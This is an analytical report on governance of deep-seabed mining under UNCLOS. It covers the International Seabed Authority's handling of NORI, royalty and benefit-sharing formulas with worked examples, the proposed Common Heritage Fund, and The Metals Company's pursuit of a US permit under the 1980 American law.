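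On 5 June NORI sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, and its Tongan sister company brought a parallel case. These were the Chamber's first contentious proceedings, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). NORI wanted the judges to suspend the inquiry. They refused, but on 18 July they unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions well enough for NORI to answer them. According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the Chamber may review whether the Authority follows due process, but UNCLOS bars it from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion.

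The order shows that a court can check the Authority, at least on procedure. But only states, the Authority, contractors and would-be contractors can use this court, so an environmental group or a fishing community that objects to a contract has to persuade a government to sue.

Two days after the order, the Council extended NORI's contract for five years (International Seabed Authority (2026)). Its grounds are in the two-page report *Application for extension of the contract for exploration for polymetallic nodules* (International Seabed Authority (2026)), in which the Commission concluded that NORI had tried in good faith to comply but could not complete its preparations for reasons beyond its control. The Commission did not specify those reasons, though the unfinished exploitation regulations are an obvious possibility. NORI had also argued that economic circumstances did not justify moving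 on to mining. That argument is odd, because its sister company was asking the United States for a permit to mine at the time.

Louisa Casson of Greenpeace called the contract extension a "dangerous precedent", according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Some governments stressed in the Council that renewal was "not a sign of approval", Oceanographic's *Deep sea mining* reports. Nauru wanted seabed governance to be workable for small island states, as quoted by the Pacific news agency PINA.

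The Authority had assured the judges that the extension was "entirely separate" from the inquiry. Keeping them separate protected NORI from losing its contract on an unproven suspicion, and a refusal without a finding might well have failed in court. But the two are hard to separate in substance, because the test for an extension includes good-faith efforts to comply with the contract, and the inquiry was still examining whether NORI had complied. In its *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2026), the Authority emphasised that the judges had decided nothing about the merits.

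### Why the Enterprise still does not mine

The reserved areas were supposed to give the Enterprise sites to mine, but under the 1994 terms it has no ships, money or independent management. The secretariat acts on its behalf, but only collects information and studies possible joint ventures.

When the Council approves another operator's mine or receives a proposal for a joint venture with the Enterprise, it must consider whether the Enterprise should operate independently. There is no mine yet, but Nautilus proposed a joint venture in 2012. The Council decided the following year that it was too early for the Enterprise to operate independently. Poland expressed interest in 2018, but nothing came of it. In 2023 the Council created a post for an interim director-general, which gives the Enterprise someone to speak for it.

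The Enterprise faces a partly circular problem. It is an unattractive partner because it has no money or staff, but it needs a partner to show that a venture would make commercial sense, and the Agreement requires this before the Council may let it operate independently. Meanwhile, companies sponsored by developing states have taken seven reserved areas. The Enterprise may decide first whether it wants a reserved area, but this right is of little use while it cannot pay for a survey ship.

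The Agreement also gives the contractor that surveyed and contributed a reserved area the first right to become the Enterprise's partner there. If the Enterprise does not apply for the area within 15 years of becoming independent or of the area being reserved, whichever is later, the contractor may apply, but must offer the Enterprise a place in the venture. The Enterprise is not yet independent, so the 15 years have not begun.

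Full funding probably would not have produced a mine by now. States with far more money have explored since 2001 without opening one. But a funded Enterprise would have given developing countries an alternative to finding a foreign company.

### Closed meetings and a contested election

The Commission does most of its work in closed session, and contractors' annual reports are confidential. The Authority usually defends this by saying that the material includes commercially valuable data, which UNCLOS forbids the Commission's members to disclose. This justifies secrecy about where the richest nodules are, but it is a weak argument for withholding the Commission's reasons for recommending a contract.

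In 2017, after an outside review, the Assembly encouraged the Commission to hold more open meetings. Two years later the Authority opened a public database of contractors' environmental data. The Commission has also begun to identify contractors whose performance needs attention. This evidently has some effect, since in July 2025 the Cook Islands' company wrote to the Secretary-General to complain about being identified and about the process used.

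Critics also think the Authority is too close to the companies. For some years the German member of the Commission came from the federal geological institute that holds Germany's contracts. In 2018 Michael Lodge, then Secretary-General, appeared in a promotional video for DeepGreen, later renamed The Metals Company. The following year DeepGreen's chief executive, Gerard Barron, addressed the Council from Nauru's seat. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the Authority had given the company data on reserved areas that helped it choose its sites. The Authority and the company both denied any impropriety. In 2023 a German minister accused Lodge of taking sides in the negotiations, which he denied.

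Lodge ran for a third four-year term in 2024. Kiribati, whose seabed company was still working with The Metals Company's subsidiary, nominated him. His opponent was Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer at the UN Environment Programme who promised more transparency. Before the vote, The New York Times reported that a diplomat from Kiribati had suggested she withdraw in return for a senior post at the Authority. Lodge denied any involvement. On 2 August the Assembly elected Carvalho by 79 votes to 34.

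The election is good evidence that members can remove a Secretary-General they no longer trust. It changed less than some of Carvalho's supporters hoped, because the Secretary-General does not control the Commission's rules or the Council's votes. At the July 2026 meetings, members granted mining companies provisional observer status. Greenpeace thinks this strengthens the industry's influence, and Martin Webeler of WWF Germany said it "sends the wrong signal at the wrong time", according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026). The change has some merit, because environmental groups already attend as observers and a company is easier to hold to account when it speaks under its own name than when it speaks from a government's seat. But members have not barred companies from doing both.

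Delegates at the same meetings again postponed a review of whether the Authority is fulfilling its mandate for the benefit of all humanity. UNCLOS requires such a review every five years, but the Assembly has completed only one since 1994.

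## How the proceeds of seabed mining would be divided

The Authority has not distributed any mining revenue, because nobody has mined commercially under its rules. Members' dues and contractors' fees pay for its work. In 1967 Pardo expected the seabed to bring in at least $5 billion a year for poor countries by 1975.

Two sets of rules have yet to be adopted. One would set what mining companies pay, and the Council is negotiating it along with the exploitation regulations. The other would govern how the Authority shares what remains after its expenses, and the Finance Committee has been working on it since 2018. Gu (2026), in *The ISA's approach to equitable benefit sharing*, considers the sharing rules a legal precondition for mining, which would mean the Authority must decide who benefits before mining begins.

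### What a mine would pay

The 1994 Agreement requires a system of payments that is "fair both to the contractor and to the Authority", a principle that the International Seabed Authority's *Equalization Measure Briefing Note* (2023) restates. Negotiators have considered two kinds of charge. A royalty is a percentage of the value of the metal, while a profit share is a percentage of what the company has left after its costs. A royalty is easier to check, because anyone can look up metal prices and weigh nodules, but the company owes it even in years when it loses money. Under a profit share, the company pays little or nothing in bad years, but it has a reason to overstate its costs or to sell nodules cheaply to a sister company that processes them.

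In 2023 a working group of the Council was considering four payment options, which differed mainly in whether the royalty stayed fixed, moved with metal prices or came with a share of profits. Consultants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) calculated that each would raise $3.6 billion to $3.7 billion over the life of a mine, or about $90 million to $105 million a year. The choice therefore matters less for how much mankind gets on average than for who bears the risk when metal prices fall.

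One version has since become the working assumption, though the Council has not adopted its figures. *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, Cooper's 2026 consultant's report for the Authority, describes a royalty of 2.5 per cent for the first five years of production and 7.5 per cent after that, although one of its revenue estimates uses 7 per cent as the later rate. The starting rate is half the 5 per cent that a company paying only a royalty would have owed at first under the 1982 text. This low rate lets the company recover part of its investment first. The company would also pay an annual reporting fee of $1 million and a fixed annual fee of $500,000.

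Algeria, speaking for the African Group, objected in 2018 and 2019 that royalties on this scale would pay mankind too little. The modelling started from the return an investor would need and assigned the Authority what was left. The group wanted to start from the value of the minerals that mankind, as their owner, gives up for good. Germany's Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies made a similar complaint in a policy brief. According to RNRF's *A Comprehensive Approach to the Payment Mechanism for Deep Seabed Mining*, it thought the talks put enabling mining ahead of fair compensation for the lost resources. A study published by Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2025), goes further and argues that mining should be allowed only if it brings humanity a net benefit.

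The African Group has a good point, since an owner does not usually set a price by asking what return the buyer would like. But a royalty high enough to deter mining would raise nothing, and the 1994 Agreement ties the rates to those for similar mines on land. Whether 7.5 per cent is too low depends on the costs of mining at commercial scale, which no one has yet observed. Suppose a mine sells $1.6 billion of metal a year, so that the later royalty comes to $120 million. The Authority would get 30 per cent of the surplus if the mine cost $1.2 billion a year to run, but only 15 per cent if it cost $800 million.

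Companies also pay tax to their sponsoring states, at very different rates. On a taxable profit of $200 million, a company whose sponsor charges 25 per cent pays $50 million more than one whose sponsor charges nothing. The working group has therefore looked at an "equalization measure", an extra payment to the Authority from companies that pay little tax at home. Without one, a company could keep more of its profit by choosing a sponsor with low taxes, and none of the tax forgone by the sponsor would go to mankind.

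### What comes off before anyone is paid

The Authority's running costs have first call on the money. They are about $13.5 million a year under the 2025–2026 budget and would rise once there were mines to inspect. The next deduction is for an economic assistance fund, which would compensate developing countries that mine the same metals on land. For the mine above, with running costs rounded up to $14 million and a quarter of the royalty set aside for compensation, the sums look like this (leaving out the two annual fees):

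| | Each of years 1 to 5 | Each year from year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Metal sold | $1,600 million | $1,600 million |
| Royalty | $40 million | $120 million |
| Running costs | $14 million | $14 million |
| Compensation for land-based producers | $10 million | $30 million |
| Left to share | $16 million | $76 million |

The quarter for compensation is only an illustration, which Cooper takes from a 2023 article by Daniel Wilde and colleagues. The Council would set the real amount on the Finance Committee's recommendation. A 2020 study for the Authority identified 13 developing countries whose economies seabed mining was most likely to hurt, but did not estimate what they would need.

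The compensation might be large. A country that exports $2 billion of cobalt a year would lose $200 million a year if seabed mining pushed the price down by 10 per cent, and the mine in the table pays only $120 million in royalties at the higher rate. The country would also have to show that seabed mining caused the loss, because it would get nothing if the price fell because of a recession or a new battery design. The 1994 Agreement does not promise full compensation, since the fund can draw only on miners' payments and voluntary contributions.

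The International Seabed Authority's *ISA Technical Study 31*, published by its secretariat in 2022, suggests a possible third deduction, which would repay members for the dues they paid before mining began. Members paid $144 million between 1998 and 2020 to run a body that was meant to be funded by mining revenue. The Authority might repay them first, as its original investors, because states that join after mining starts would otherwise benefit without having contributed to these costs. In the example, repayment would take everything left to share in the first five years and $64 million of the $76 million in the sixth. Most of it would go to rich countries and China, because they paid most of the dues. Repayment is defensible as the return of a loan, but it would be odd for a fund meant to favour developing countries to make its first payments mostly to these states.

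UNCLOS also allows the Authority to spend mining revenue on the Enterprise. Since members no longer have a duty to finance a mine for it, the study assumes this deduction will be zero.

### How a formula would divide the rest

The study's starting point is that the nodules belong equally to everyone, so a country's share should follow its population. It then shifts money towards poorer countries, because UNCLOS requires particular consideration for them. The International Seabed Authority (2023) explains that its consultants compared three formulas using standard measures of inequality and global welfare. The original one, from 2019, is:

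Sᵢ = Pᵢ × (G ÷ Gᵢ)^η ÷ the sum of Pⱼ × (G ÷ Gⱼ)^η over all N countries

- Sᵢ is country i's share of the money.
- Pᵢ is its share of the total population of all the countries that are party to UNCLOS.
- Gᵢ is its gross national income per head, averaged over three years.
- G is the world average of the same figure.
- η (eta) determines how strongly the formula favours poor countries.
- N is the number of parties that receive a share, 167 when the consultants did the work, and j stands for each of them in turn.

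When η is 0, each country's share depends only on its population. When η is 1, a person in a country with half the average income counts twice, and a person in a country with twice the average counts half. When η is 2, the first person counts four times and the second counts a quarter. Dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to 100 per cent. It also cancels G, so the choice of average does not affect the result.

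The consultants inferred η from the UN's scale of dues because they did not want to choose it by their own moral judgement. They treated the dues as an income tax meant to impose the same sacrifice on every country. They reasoned that governments had settled the dues without thinking about seabed money, and so had honestly revealed how much redistribution they would accept. The inference is fairly weak, because dues result from hard bargaining and are capped for the largest payer, and a government may be more willing to share a windfall than to pay more tax.

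Suppose three countries share $100 million. Alta has 100 million people and an income of $2,000 per head. Brisa is just as poor but has only 1 million people. Corda has 20 million people and an income of $40,000 per head. If we take $10,000 as the average income and set η at 1, each person in Alta or Brisa counts five times and each person in Corda counts a quarter. Multiplying by population in millions gives 500 for Alta, 5 for Brisa and 5 for Corda. Alta therefore gets 500/510 of the money, or about $98 million, and the other two get about $1 million each.

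| Rule | Alta (large, poor) | Brisa (small, poor) | Corda (rich) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population only (η = 0) | $82.6m | $0.8m | $16.5m |
| Original formula (η = 1) | $98.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| More weight on income (η = 2) | $99.0m | $1.0m | $0.05m |
| Geometric mean | $83.3m | $8.3m | $8.3m |
| η = 1, with at least 5% for every country | $90.0m | $5.0m | $5.0m |
| η = 1, with at least 5% for poor countries only | $94.1m | $5.0m | $0.9m |

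Putting more weight on income takes money from Corda but hardly helps Brisa, because almost all of it goes to Alta, which has a much larger population. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* (2020) tests the same change by raising η from its base-case value to 2. Brisa does much better when population counts for less or when there is a minimum share. But a minimum for every country also raises the payment to Corda fivefold, so a minimum meant to help the poor needs an income test.

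The minimum is hard to reconcile with the view that the nodules belong equally to every person. It gives Brisa $5 per person, while Alta, which is just as poor, gets 90 cents. The practical argument for it is that a government needs a certain sum to run even one training programme, however few people it governs.

The geometric-mean row uses the formula the consultants came to prefer, as Cooper describes it. It multiplies a country's population share by its share of inverse income (one divided by income per head), takes the square root, and scales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The square root reduces the effect of large populations. According to the consultants, this formula produced the greatest global welfare and the lowest relative inequality of the three. In July 2023 the Finance Committee called it "a useful starting point for conversation".

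The payments that Cooper lists under the geometric-mean formula do not fit that formula's square root. Apart from countries at the minimum or maximum share, they are almost exactly proportional to population divided by income per head, which is what the original formula gives when η is 1. A small, poor state should ask to see the calculation behind either formula before supporting it. In the example, the difference between the two formulas is worth more than $7 million to Brisa.

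All the formulas treat mankind as a group of states, and they leave out the United States and every other country outside UNCLOS. They also make it hard to include peoples who are not yet self-governing, whom the convention names as beneficiaries but who cannot join the Authority. Cooper would let these peoples apply for grants if the state that administers them agreed, but would count the money against that state's allocation, which would give the state a reason to refuse.

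### What each country might receive

The largest estimates of individual payments come from an unexpected place. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a 2026 study, worked for Greenpeace International, which opposes seabed mining. They assume that six mines open by the early 2030s and apply a sharing rule that the economist Dale Squires proposed to the Finance Committee in 2025. Their estimates, in 2018 dollars per year, are:

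| | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | $2,334,000 | $12,169,000 | $23,638,000 |
| Average African country | $344,000 | $1,775,000 | $3,448,000 |
| Average Pacific island state | $46,000 | $241,000 | $468,000 |

The estimated payments for the first period are roughly 0.001 per cent of GDP. Since the average African country gets 0.49 per cent of all royalties, the estimates imply total royalties of about $70 million a year at first and $700 million by the end.

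The Authority's own model shows how various round sums would be divided, but does not predict revenue. If there were $250 million a year to share, India would get $40.8 million, China $17 million, Bangladesh $11.3 million, Nigeria $9.1 million and Brazil $2.5 million. Fiji, Belize, the Maldives, Barbados and Singapore would each get the minimum share, $28,788. Singapore's income per head is ten times Fiji's, so this is a real example of the Corda problem. The model also caps each country's share at 16.31 per cent, which affects only India, which would otherwise get more than a quarter. Divided equally among everyone in the member states, $250 million is less than four cents per person.

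Greenpeace's researchers therefore give these countries larger shares than the Authority's model does. If royalties were $700 million, the model would give Brazil about $7 million, less than a third of the researchers' figure, and Fiji about $80,000. (The Pacific average may be higher partly because it includes Papua New Guinea, which has about ten times as many people as Fiji.) The gap comes from the sharing formula, which matters more for Brazil than whether the seabed yields twice as much metal.

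The estimates by Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet are probably too high for two other reasons. They calculate each country's payment from total royalties, although they emphasise that running costs and compensation are deducted first. Six mines by the early 2030s would also be remarkably fast for an industry that does not yet have regulations. They call the scenarios purely hypothetical and use them to test whether the system could pay out much even if mining went well.

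The study also calculates that mining companies would receive 98 per cent of the revenue at first and 94 per cent later. These percentages make the split look more unequal than it is, because companies would have to pay for ships, fuel and processing out of their share, as the study acknowledges. Its complaint that developing countries have no guaranteed minimum payment is fairer. The Authority's model does set a minimum, but as a percentage of the pool, so the payment would shrink if metal prices fell.

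Cooper estimates, more optimistically, that NORI's area alone could bring the Authority $240 million to $285 million a year. He scales up the MIT estimate because The Metals Company plans to collect 8.2 million dry tonnes of nodules a year there, compared with 3 million in the MIT model. The Authority would receive this money only if the company reached full production and paid it, but the company currently plans to mine under an American permit.

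Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet conclude that states should adopt a moratorium. Small payments alone do not justify one, since they could equally be a reason to raise the royalty or to stop dividing the money 170 ways. But they do undermine the claim that poor countries need seabed mining for their budgets, because by any estimate it would bring most of them less than a modest aid project would.

### A fund instead of payments

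A 1971 UN report warned that cash payments to governments might split the money into pieces too small to matter, and suggested international programmes instead. Later in the 1970s, nine states, including Austria, Nepal, Singapore and Zambia, proposed a Common Heritage Fund, though only for payments from the outer continental shelf. In 2022 the Authority's secretariat revived the idea as a "Seabed Sustainability Fund", and the Finance Committee soon restored the older name. In July 2025 the Assembly asked for a detailed concept of the fund as "one of the possible ways" to distribute mining revenue, which led to Cooper's report.

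The fund would pay for global public goods, such as knowledge of deep-sea ecosystems. These goods benefit everyone, and one country can use them without leaving less for the others. Because no government captures the whole benefit, each tends to spend too little on them. The International Seabed Authority's technical study gives three reasons for funding projects instead of giving governments cash. Governments might not spend the cash on their people, and they would have little reason to consider effects on other countries or later generations. In the early years, each payment would also be too small for anything substantial.

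Under Cooper's plan, a formula would still set the most each country could apply for, but countries would not receive the money automatically. Governments, universities and regional bodies would propose projects in ocean science, training or technology transfer. The plan would reserve a fifth of this money for especially promising proposals. A separate part of the fund would support training and research centres, of which the Authority now has two, in Qingdao and Alexandria.

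This would work badly for the smallest countries. If $250 million were available, Fiji could apply for $28,788, and the fund would offer up to $15,000 to help prepare the application. The fund would cost about $2.2 million a year to run at first. Cooper reports that fund managers regard 3.5 to 4.5 per cent of total resources as a normal share for administration, so the fund would need at least $50 million a year to stay within that range. The hypothetical mine would leave only $16 million to share in each of its first five years.

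The fund's supporters are mainly the secretariat and its consultants, along with some members of the Finance Committee who think it would be more effective than direct payments, though Cooper suggests that the fund could make direct payments too. Direct payments are cheaper and simpler, and they let a government decide what its people need, which may be a clinic rather than a research cruise. Gu sees the appeal of a fund that keeps money away from, for example, a government at war, but she worries that it would reduce what developing countries receive and depart from the kind of justice that the drafters of UNCLOS had in mind. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet accept research and training as legitimate benefits, but suspect that states would be settling for them because there is so little cash, not because they think this is the fairest way to share.

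Wilde and colleagues warn that the fund could subsidise the industry. Contractors already have to train people from developing countries, and if the fund paid for that training, mankind's share of the proceeds would be covering the miners' costs. Cooper would therefore prohibit grants for anything a contractor already has to do.

Dividing the proceeds also means deciding how much to leave for later generations, who will not have the nodules. The economist John Hartwick showed in 1977 that a society can maintain its consumption while it uses up a mineral if it invests the whole surplus from the mineral in other kinds of capital. A fund could do this by saving the revenue and spending only the real return of 3 or 4 per cent a year. If it saved $50 million a year for twenty years, it would have $1 billion, ignoring the returns along the way, and could then spend $30 million to $40 million a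 year indefinitely. In the first year it could spend less than $2 million. The Finance Committee rejects this model in its draft objectives, which would have the fund spend its money on projects. Cooper agrees for now but would reconsider an endowment every five years. He argues that research and training are themselves investments for future generations. That is true of some research and training, but it is much harder to verify than the balance of a fund.

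Under the draft regulations of 2024, the Authority's existing organs would run the fund. The secretariat would write funding proposals, administer the money and monitor the results. The Legal and Technical Commission, which recommends mining contracts, would give scientific advice on grants paid for by those contracts. Cooper objects to both arrangements. He wants other bodies to write the proposals, an independent panel to score them, and a strict separation between grantmakers and those who regulate miners. These changes would cost little and deserve support whatever formula states choose. They would not solve the underlying problem that the Authority would have more money to spend the more mining it approved.

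## How states and companies have gone around the Authority

A company that does not want to wait for the Authority's exploitation regulations has two options. Its sponsoring state can invoke a clause of the 1994 Agreement that gives the Authority two years to finish the regulations, or the company can apply to the United States, which never joined UNCLOS and licenses seabed mining under its own law. The Metals Company, the Canadian group that owns NORI, has tried both.

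### The two-year rule

Any state whose company intends to apply to mine the seabed may ask the Council to complete the regulations, and the Council then has two years to do so. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan. It would have to judge the plan by the convention, the Agreement and any rules it had adopted provisionally.

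The clause protects companies from a Council that prevents mining by never finishing the regulations. But the Council must adopt the regulations by consensus, so once a state has triggered the deadline, any Council member can keep the Council from meeting it. A member that opposes mining takes a risk when it blocks the regulations, because the Council might end up considering a proposed mine with no agreed royalty, inspection rules or environmental standards.

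Governments disagree about how much freedom the clause leaves the Council. Read strictly, "shall" applies to both "consider" and "approve", so the Council has to approve the plan. Many Council members have answered that considering a plan would be pointless if they had to approve it. Their view is more persuasive, since the Council must apply the convention, which requires it to protect the marine environment. But a company with a pending application could reasonably argue for the strict reading in court.

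Nauru invoked the rule on behalf of NORI in June 2021, with effect from 9 July, so the Council had until 9 July 2023. Because of the pandemic, the Council had not met in person since February 2020. It added meetings but still missed the deadline. NORI had not applied, so there was no plan to consider. Later that month the Council declared that commercial mining should not take place without regulations, and set a target of adopting them in 2025.

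The Council missed that target too. Its declaration was a political commitment and could not repeal a treaty clause, so a company could still apply for provisional approval today. NORI planned to apply in June 2025, but in March its parent company turned to the United States instead. As a result, no company has applied under the rule. Nauru's notice made the Council work faster, but it also alarmed governments that had paid little attention to the seabed, and several of them soon called for a moratorium.

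### Where the regulations stand

In July 2025 the Council finished its second reading of all 107 draft regulations. The text still had many brackets around disputed wording, according to IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code*. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes progress since then on test mining, regional environmental plans and rules against monopolies, but the Council has still not adopted the regulations.

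Some of the disputes still unresolved after March 2026 directly affect companies like NORI. One is about statements of liability from parent companies, which could cover damage that a subsidiary cannot pay for. Members also disagree about which information contractors may keep confidential and how to protect the interests of nearby coastal states.

They also disagree about the order of work. The African Group wants standards on inspection and remote monitoring in place before the first mining application arrives, and the Netherlands wants the same for a standard on who effectively controls a company. China replied that the list of things to finish first should not keep growing. Both positions make sense, because a company needs to know the standards before it can design a mine to meet them, but a government that wants to delay mining can keep proposing new ones.

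Sissel Eriksen, who chairs the Legal and Technical Commission, reported that many contractors were spending much less on exploration than planned, and that they blamed the missing regulations. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the Council next meets on 8–19 March and 12–23 July 2027. It cannot adopt the regulations before March 2027 unless it calls an extra session.

### The campaign for a moratorium

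At the UN Ocean Conference in June 2022, Palau and Fiji launched an alliance of states for a moratorium on seabed mining, and Samoa soon joined them. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries, just over a quarter of the Authority's members, wanted a moratorium or a "precautionary pause". Among them, France has called for an outright ban, while others would allow mining once scientists know enough about the damage and the Authority has strong rules.

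The scientific case rests on how little anyone knows about the animals and how slowly the seabed recovers. Biologists estimate that about nine in ten species in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the main nodule field in the Pacific, have no scientific name. Tracks left there by a test machine in 1979 were still visible more than forty years later, although some animals had returned. Some species live attached to the nodules, which take millions of years to grow, so mining removes their habitat for millions of years.

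Supporters of seabed mining answer that UNCLOS created the Authority to organise mining, and that a pause without an end date would deny developing countries the income the convention promised them. They also argue that mining on land damages the environment, including rainforests. The income argument is weak because the payments would be small for most countries. The comparison with mining on land is stronger, but it supports seabed mining only if seabed metal replaces metal from land instead of adding to the total.

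France, Germany and the United Kingdom all support a moratorium or pause, yet together they hold or sponsor six exploration contracts. These positions are consistent as long as they want to study the seabed and not mine it. Mining is paused in practice while the regulations remain unfinished, but a company could end the pause by using the two-year rule. No decision by the Authority, however large the majority, would stop the United States from issuing a permit.

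### The American law of 1980

The U.S. Congress passed the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* in 1980, while the Law of the Sea conference was still negotiating. The act treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or laying cables, which each state must exercise with reasonable regard for the interests of others. It regulates American citizens and ships wherever they are, so an American company needs a permit to mine the seabed even though the United States claims no sovereignty over it or ownership of it.

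The permit recognises the company's right to own, transport, use and sell the nodules it recovers. But the permit is exclusive only against other Americans and the nationals of "reciprocating states". Congress created that category for the countries with which the United States exchanged recognition of mining sites in the 1980s, all seven of which have since joined UNCLOS. Under the American theory, a Chinese ship could legally mine the same field if it showed reasonable regard for the interests of others. If it interfered with the American operation, the Secretary of State would have to try to settle the dispute peacefully.

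Congress meant the act to be temporary. It noted in the findings that the United States had voted for the 1970 Declaration expecting a treaty to define the common heritage, and one stated purpose of the act is to encourage such a treaty. Congress also provided for a fund to share revenue with other countries, financed by a tax of 3.75 per cent on a fifth of the metal's value, or 0.75 per cent of the full value. For a mine selling $1.6 billion of metal a year, the tax would be $12 million, compared with $120 million under the later royalty rate that the Authority is considering. The tax expired in 1990, so a company that mined under the act now would not have to share any revenue with other countries.

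The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handles applications. A company originally needed an exploration licence before it could apply for a "commercial recovery permit", the American term for permission to mine. Since NOAA changed its regulations in January 2026, a company with enough exploration data can apply for both together. The table follows the steps in the Environmental Law Institute's *DSHMRA Fact Sheet* (2026) and shows how far The Metals Company's main application has progressed.

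| Step | Time allowed | The Metals Company |
|---|---|---|
| NOAA checks that the application contains the required information | 30 days, plus up to 60 for the company to fill gaps | Full compliance on 28 April 2026 |
| Other agencies and the public comment | At least 60 days for the public | 19 August to 19 October 2026 |
| NOAA certifies that the company and its plan qualify | 100 days, which NOAA can exceed if it explains why | Expected by mid-December 2026 |
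| NOAA proposes conditions and publishes a draft environmental impact statement | 180 days after certification, or longer for good cause | By mid-June 2027, if NOAA keeps to 180 days |
| The public comments again, NOAA holds a hearing and makes a final decision | 180 days after the draft | By mid-December 2027 on the same assumption |

Before issuing a permit, NOAA must find in writing that the mine will not unreasonably interfere with other states' freedoms, conflict with a treaty in force for the United States, or risk armed conflict. The treaty test is easy to pass because UNCLOS is not in force for the United States. NOAA must also conclude that no significant adverse effect on the environment can reasonably be expected, which is harder because the machines would strip nodules and the top layer of sediment from large areas. A permit will almost certainly bring a lawsuit over the environmental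 finding.

NOAA has never issued a recovery permit, and its *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* lists only two exploration licences in force. They date from 1984, and Lockheed Martin now holds both.

### The Metals Company's application

In March 2025, just before the last day of a Council session in Kingston, The Metals Company announced that it would apply to the United States. On 24 April President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14285, directing officials to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 act and to report on whether an international mechanism for sharing the benefits would be feasible. Within days, the company's American subsidiary applied for a permit to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone and for two exploration licences.

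In early 2026 the subsidiary made a much larger application under the new combined procedure. It covers a tract called USA-A, which is about 65,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Sri Lanka. The Metals Company's *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance* (2026) puts the resource there at 619 million tonnes of wet nodules, enough for about fifty years at the 12 million tonnes a year that the company eventually wants to collect. The combined application replaced an earlier request for an exploration licence over the same tract, according to NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026).

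A separate application, for exploration only, covers USA-B, a tract of about 122,000 square kilometres. NOAA certified the application in May 2026. The certificate confirms only that the company and its plan qualify, and NOAA still has to complete an environmental review before it can issue the licence. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) mistakenly describes the licence as approved in its headline.

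On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA over its certification of an exploration application, which must be the one for USA-B, since NOAA had certified no other. They argue that NOAA broke the act's public participation rules by withholding material such as studies of environmental effects, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The case concerns procedure, so if NOAA loses, it could publish the documents and certify the application again. The case does not directly affect the larger application for USA-A.

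NOAA had expected to decide on certifying USA-A by the end of October, but in a letter of 3 November it postponed the decision to mid-December because it had more than 1,600 public comments to review. The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) makes clear that only certification is due then, although Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) describes the decision as one on the licence and permit. The company hopes to have the permit before it tests its offshore equipment in the last quarter of 2027. In May it had expected the whole process to end by March 2027.

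Erik Noble, a senior NOAA official, has been less cautious. At a conference in Japan, he promised the first certification for commercial mining within two months and the first permit within twelve, according to van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. This is welcome news for investors, but opponents could argue in court that NOAA decided to issue a permit before publishing the environmental review meant to inform that decision.

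Other companies are following. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in June NOAA found an exploration application from Deep Sea Minerals Corp. to be in substantial compliance. The US government has also sold its first leases for seabed minerals in American waters, off American Samoa. *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (Inside Climate News, 2026) describes protests at the auction, where one company bid $6 million for more than 31 million acres. These leases allow only exploration, and they don't affect the common heritage because the seabed there is within national jurisdiction.

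### Whether the common heritage binds a country outside the treaty

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the United States has no duties under Part XI. It could still have similar duties under customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. A custom forms when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. A state that objects persistently while the custom is forming is usually exempt.

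The American government maintains that the Authority regulates mining only for the parties to UNCLOS, which the United States has not joined. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* quotes the American delegation's 1983 argument that neither the conference nor the future parties had "global legislative power". UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. can mine the deep seabed without ratifying UNCLOS* says that American foreign relations law requires the country to claim no sovereignty over the seabed and to have due regard for other nations' right to mine.

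History gives some support to the American position that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas does not list mining among these freedoms, but its list is not exhaustive. The International Law Commission, which drafted the text, explained that it had left out the exploitation of the deep seabed because this did not yet have enough practical importance to need special rules. It did not call mining unlawful. But mining differs from fishing, because a fishing boat does not reserve part of the ocean, while a company with a twenty-year plan for 65,000 square kilometres is closer to occupying that area than to passing through it. The United States replies that its permit excludes only other Americans.

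Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, warned in March 2025 that any unilateral mining would violate international law. China's foreign ministry said the executive order violated it too. At the July 2026 meetings, the Authority's members reaffirmed that it alone may regulate mining in the Area. Those who think customary law binds the United States note that UNCLOS has 172 parties, that no state voted against the 1970 Declaration, and that no state has mined commercially without the Authority's permission. They add that the United States signed the 1994 Agreement, and that a signatory should not defeat a treaty's purpose while deciding whether to ratify it.

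Both sides accept that no state may claim sovereignty over the deep seabed. They disagree about whether customary international law also forbids mining without the Authority's consent. The lack of commercial mining is weak evidence of such a ban, because mining has not been profitable, and a state that abstains for that reason isn't following a rule. The parties' statements are better evidence of what they believe the law is.

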